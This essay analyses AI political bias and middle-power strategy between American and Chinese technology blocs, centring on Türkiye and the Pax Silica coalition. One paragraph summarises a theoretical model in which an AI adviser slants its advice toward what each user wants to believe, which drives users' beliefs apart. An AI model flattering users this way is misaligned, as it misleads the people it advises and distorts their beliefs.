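Ülgen (2025) took his argument to a wider audience that May with *Biased AI Models Are Increasing Political Polarization*, an article in the magazine Foreign Policy. He began with the printing press, which widened religious freedom but also deepened the divisions behind the Thirty Years' War. He then discussed social media, first welcomed as good for democracy, and warned that AI models with hidden ideological filters could follow the same path, especially if users don't know the filters exist. Foreign Policy's *List of AI articles* summarized the piece as claiming that tools from different countries give "wildly divergent views". That overstates the findings of the January study, in which all five models defended democracy and human rights as universal values.

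The headline goes further than his data, because he tested chatbots and not the people who use them. The same is true of the two larger studies. Other experiments have shown that AI can persuade people, so a change of opinion is plausible, but its size can't be measured from a model's answers alone. For polarisation to occur, people in the same society would also have to receive different answers, perhaps because they use different models. If nearly everyone relied on one slanted chatbot, their views might instead move closer together, which would be a different problem.

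Flattery can drive users' beliefs apart more directly. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, an AI system tilts its advice towards what each user would like to believe. Users who don't realise this mistake its agreement for information, and their beliefs diverge. This could happen even if every AI model came from the same country.

### His advice to users

Ülgen recommends comparing two models and writing better prompts. In his paper, he also calls for a digital literacy programme designed by governments and industry, tools that show several models' answers side by side, and more openness about training data. He wants AI companies to teach users about the models' drawbacks, and policymakers to check for bias in any model they rely on.

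Comparing models is easy and would have exposed most of the contrasts Ülgen found. It works less well when the models share a bias. ChatGPT and DeepSeek, for example, will probably both lean further towards Beijing when asked about Taiwan in Mandarin than in English. Asking in a second language would be a better check, and it follows directly from his experiment with Qwen, but he doesn't recommend it. Careful prompts can draw out the other side of an argument, but they can't restore facts or viewpoints that censors kept out of the training text.

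Digital literacy has a similar limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, users who understand the AI's motives can discount the predictable slant, but they learn less than they would from an honest adviser. Digital literacy still seems worth teaching, because users who don't see the slant do worse. But Ülgen describes a contest between governments, and in much of his advice he asks individuals to defend themselves against it.

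His call for openness about training data comes closer to the source of the problem. Waight and colleagues had to infer what commercial models were trained on because the companies don't publish it. Developers can also filter the training text, which users can't do from a chat window. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer blocked sites linked to Russian state media in every language and filtered Russian text on certain topics more strictly, partly because a French government agency had exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian propaganda sites in 2024. But this filtering leaves a company to decide what counts as propaganda, so the public would need to know what it removed.

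## What should middle powers do between an American and a Chinese technology bloc?

In their July 2026 paper for EDAM, Karabulut and Ülgen advise Türkiye to work with Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, on specific projects while keeping its other partners. They also see membership as a kind of insurance against losing access to American AI. The advice is sensible, but membership probably offers less protection than they suggest, and since July Washington has considered making countries choose a side.

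### What Pax Silica offers

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States in December 2025. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. They include India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kazakhstan, Argentina and the Philippines. Taiwan takes part in some activities but has not signed.

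The EU joined Pax Silica in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) justifies this partly as a contribution to the EU's own technological sovereignty. But one of the main slogans at that month's Pax Silica summit was "innovation sovereignty", which Karabulut and Ülgen explain as the ability to create and scale up new technologies. Speakers contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", meaning control of existing technologies. Brussels wants some of that control too, so it may have joined for reasons that Washington doesn't share.

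A looser text, the AI Opportunity statement, has 35 signatories, including Türkiye, but commits them to very little. In the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, governments express their "desire" for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation.

Karabulut and Ülgen list the main projects, all of which date from the first half of 2026:

| Project | Purpose | Scale or status |
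|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | Starting finance for projects, to attract private and partner-government money | About $250 million |
| Edge AI package | Trusted devices, operating systems and AI software for the Indo-Pacific | About $200 million |
| Economic zone in the Philippines | An industrial hub on the island of Luzon | About 16 km², planned |
| Critical minerals forum | More varied supplies of minerals and rare earths | 54 countries and the European Commission |
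| Concierge service | Faster exports of American AI hardware, software and advice to partners | Pilot |
| Pax Pass | Finance and quicker paperwork for AI goods passing through the Panama Canal | Pilot |
| Chip manufacturing school | Training for senior managers | Run with Stanford University |

The fund and the Edge AI package total about $450 million, while South Korea alone plans a $576 billion AI chip drive, according to a Reuters report cited in the paper. The money is therefore a poor reason to join, and the main attraction is access to American technology. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a think-tank commentary, praises the Stanford and Panama projects but finds few tangible results so far.

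### Shared investment or a tool against China?

Karabulut and Ülgen write that Pax Silica could be a joint investment programme that benefits every member through new suppliers, infrastructure and common standards, or it could be a tool of the US-Chinese rivalry. Its official aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" suggests that China is the target, and the United States would largely set the standards, security criteria and investment priorities. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India reached a similar view in March 2026, describing Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote American technology abroad.

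Both readings can be true. A refinery in Kazakhstan could create jobs there and weaken China's hold on minerals. The difference matters when interests clash, for example if Kazakhstan wants to sell the output to China.

Karabulut and Ülgen mainly object that the gains will probably be unequal. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do the most profitable work, such as chip design and advanced manufacturing, while other members mostly supply minerals, energy or labour. The richer members are likely to set the agenda and keep more of the value. In the Philippines, some workers' and farmers' groups already fear that outsiders' priorities will override local ones in the new economic zone.

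They also find it unclear how the coalition makes decisions. It has no binding way to enforce its plans and hasn't tied its goals to measurable targets. Members lack skilled people in fields such as semiconductor materials and data-centre operation, and a school for senior managers won't fix that. Its documents contain little about climate effects and water use, although the countries that host data centres may suffer the damage while others take the profits.

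### Have chip controls slowed China?

Karabulut and Ülgen write that the United States still leads in the most advanced AI chips, but that its export controls have accelerated China's efforts to become independent. They attribute this to "expert assessments", but their note cites only a video featuring Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations.

The controls have changed several times. After the first ones in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. Washington restricted those a year later and added fast memory chips to the controls in December 2024. In December 2025, however, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers.

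China still seems short of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The Huawei site is one of China's largest, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares only two sites, but the chip shortage affects all of China.

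There is also evidence that China is becoming more self-reliant. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' questions is generally less demanding than training a new model, so Huawei may still be unable to replace Nvidia for training. It is also hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused, because China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls began. Their main effect was probably to give Chinese AI companies, many of which preferred Nvidia, a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work.

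A middle power therefore can't count on China for advanced chips, because Huawei will have few to export while it struggles to supply its own market. Chinese AI models are easier to get because many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. But that may not last. In August, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

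### The advice to Türkiye

Joining Pax Silica should make it easier to obtain technology and finance, but it could create new dependence on the United States. A country that stays out keeps more freedom in foreign and economic policy but may struggle to get advanced AI infrastructure. Karabulut and Ülgen think the choice is hardest for countries with little capital or technology of their own. If the rivalry produces two separate technology systems, middle powers will find it harder to deal with both sides.

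Türkiye has some assets, but they are small by American or Chinese standards. Its AI plan for 2026–2030 aims for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity, 10,000 advanced AI specialists and 100,000 people trained to apply AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists 946 megawatts of computing equipment at one American site, Colossus 2, which is already roughly Türkiye's national target for 2030. Its rare earths won't bring much leverage by themselves either. Karabulut and Ülgen expect most of the value to come from separating and refining them, and from making advanced materials.

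Since they consider full technological sovereignty unrealistic in the short term, they recommend reducing the most serious dependencies, finding more suppliers and building expertise in selected fields. They want Ankara to judge membership by its practical terms: whether Turkish companies would get a share of the projects, who would own the patents, what export controls Türkiye would have to apply, and whether it could keep its technology ties with other countries. They call for flexible but measured engagement, based on concrete projects and mutual benefit.

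Türkiye is already an observer in Pax Silica and, according to Karabulut and Ülgen, has said it wants full membership. Observer status seems to guarantee little. Estonia became an observer in June, and the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) describes the status as an opportunity to deepen cooperation on hardware, minerals and energy infrastructure but does not mention guaranteed access to chips or models.

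Karabulut and Ülgen also warn that membership in Pax Silica could make it harder to take part in Chinese-led AI projects. They point out that Türkiye was not invited to a recent meeting of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July. This is weak evidence, because Kazakhstan was already a full member of Pax Silica when it helped found WAICO. Beijing must have had a different or additional reason for leaving Türkiye out.

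### Would membership protect Türkiye's access?

The insurance argument rests on two American decisions. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips and the most powerful closed models. Çağdaş Üngör, a political scientist at Marmara University, examined the effect on Türkiye in *The US-China Tech War* (2025), written for SWP, a Berlin think tank. Üngör explains that 18 trusted allies, including Germany, France, Australia and Japan, were to receive the best chips with few restrictions, while Türkiye was in the second tier and faced possible limits. Üngör thinks this was most probably because of Türkiye's ambiguous position between Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

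The closest allies did better under this system, but being an ally did not guarantee a place in the top tier. Poland, a NATO member like Türkiye, was also in the second tier. So were Israel and Singapore, which became founding members of Pax Silica less than a year later. The Trump administration scrapped the tiers in May 2025, before their main requirements took effect, so a country that had changed its foreign policy to reach the top tier would have gained nothing.

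The other decision came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats these interventions as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

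There is little sign that allies fared better this time. Within a week, G7 leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 would hardly have needed such a scheme if allies had been exempt. Two of its members, Britain and Japan, had belonged to Pax Silica since its launch. The EU reacted by stressing digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

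Pax Silica is non-binding, so it gives members no enforceable right to chips or models. Membership might still help when Washington next decides which countries to trust, especially if the G7 scheme goes ahead and admits other countries, so joining is worth considering while members have to give up little. But membership can't replace spare computing capacity at home, or open-weight models that Türkiye could keep running if an American company withdrew its models.

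### How rigid are the blocs?

Karabulut and Ülgen cite India and the UAE as evidence that members can still work with China. India has no general ban on Chinese products in its AI supply chains. It has also signed a minerals agreement with Brazil, which later joined WAICO. Its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, argues that a country with such wide interests has to deal with rivals at the same time. But India is a fairly easy case for Washington because it had already limited Chinese technology for its own reasons, banning TikTok in 2020 and keeping Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021.

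The UAE had more to give up. Its leading AI company, G42, promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. More recently, G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. An Emirati official told Axios that the country sought "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The UAE keeps economic ties with China, but in exchange for American chips it has accepted close supervision in the field that matters most to Washington.

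Kazakhstan is a better test of the limits because it belongs to both organisations. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, which would include Türkiye. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, adding that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways", according to the report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

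Washington had not sent the letter by late August, and Al Manassa noted that it was not a binding decision. bne IntelliNews (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which had signed up to WAICO while seeking closer ties with Washington, were already pushing back. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer questioned whether governments should rely on Trump's policies when these might not last.

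In November, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, according to Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Türkiye and the EU did not sign, nor did the Netherlands, despite the importance of its chipmaking machines.

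The blocs are therefore still loose but are tightening. An inner group may be forming within Pax Silica, and both of Karabulut and Ülgen's examples of flexible membership have joined it. This makes their advice harder to apply. A country that chooses projects one at a time keeps its freedom but gives Washington less reason to protect it in the next round of restrictions.

### Should Türkiye join at all?

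In *The Technopolar World Divides* (2026), written for SETA, a Turkish think tank close to the government, Erman Akıllı recommends dealing with both sides and joining neither. He bases this partly on Türkiye's history with the United States. Washington secretly agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Türkiye to settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, warned Ankara in 1964 that allied support might not be available if it intervened in Cyprus, and imposed an arms embargo after Türkiye intervened there in 1974. A government with that experience has good reason to doubt any insurance that Washington offers.

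Akıllı sees a deliberate strategy in Türkiye's signing the AI Opportunity statement but not the Pax Silica Declaration. The EDAM paper casts doubt on this, because if Ankara has asked for full membership, it may just not have finished joining. Akıllı also says that Türkiye has engaged with both organisations, but his evidence concerns only the American one. Türkiye's lack of an invitation to Shanghai suggests that the choice was partly Beijing's.

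His alternative is to build capacity at home. The government hopes to mobilise $10 billion for computing infrastructure and has launched a Turkish large language model, Bilge. Its largest version so far has 27 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and one with 122 billion is in development. This is progress, since Üngör had seen no completion date for a Turkish model in May 2025. But Akıllı concedes that many of the plan's figures are still targets. The new data centres would also need advanced chips, most likely American ones, so Washington could still restrict the supply.

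Üngör's work adds the EU, a partner that the EDAM paper largely ignores in its advice to Türkiye. In *The Trilemma of Turkish Techno-Nationalism* (SWP, 2025), she describes Türkiye's dependence on American chips and digital platforms, Chinese network equipment and investment, and the EU's market and research funding. Türkiye also models much of its digital law on the EU's. Reducing one dependence can deepen another. Chinese equipment, for instance, saves money but could cause trouble with Türkiye's NATO partners.

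Türkiye's two biggest telecoms operators, Turkcell and Türk Telekom, have 5G agreements with Huawei. Karabulut and Ülgen don't mention them, although Pax Silica aims to build trusted digital infrastructure and Washington has spent years trying to push Huawei out of its allies' networks. Ankara should find out whether full membership would require it to replace Huawei's equipment, because doing so could easily cost more than it received from a $250 million fund shared among many countries.

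Üngör recommends closer cooperation between Türkiye and the EU on AI, 5G and semiconductors. The customs union that Ülgen helped negotiate gives Ankara something to offer. It also attracts Chinese companies such as the carmaker BYD, which agreed to invest $1 billion in Türkiye and would gain a route into the European market. Türkiye could use its position to seek technology from both Europe and China, though that position would be less valuable if Brussels and Beijing improved their relations. The EU can't supply the most advanced AI chips, but closer ties with it would make Türkiye less dependent on the terms Washington sets for Pax Silica.
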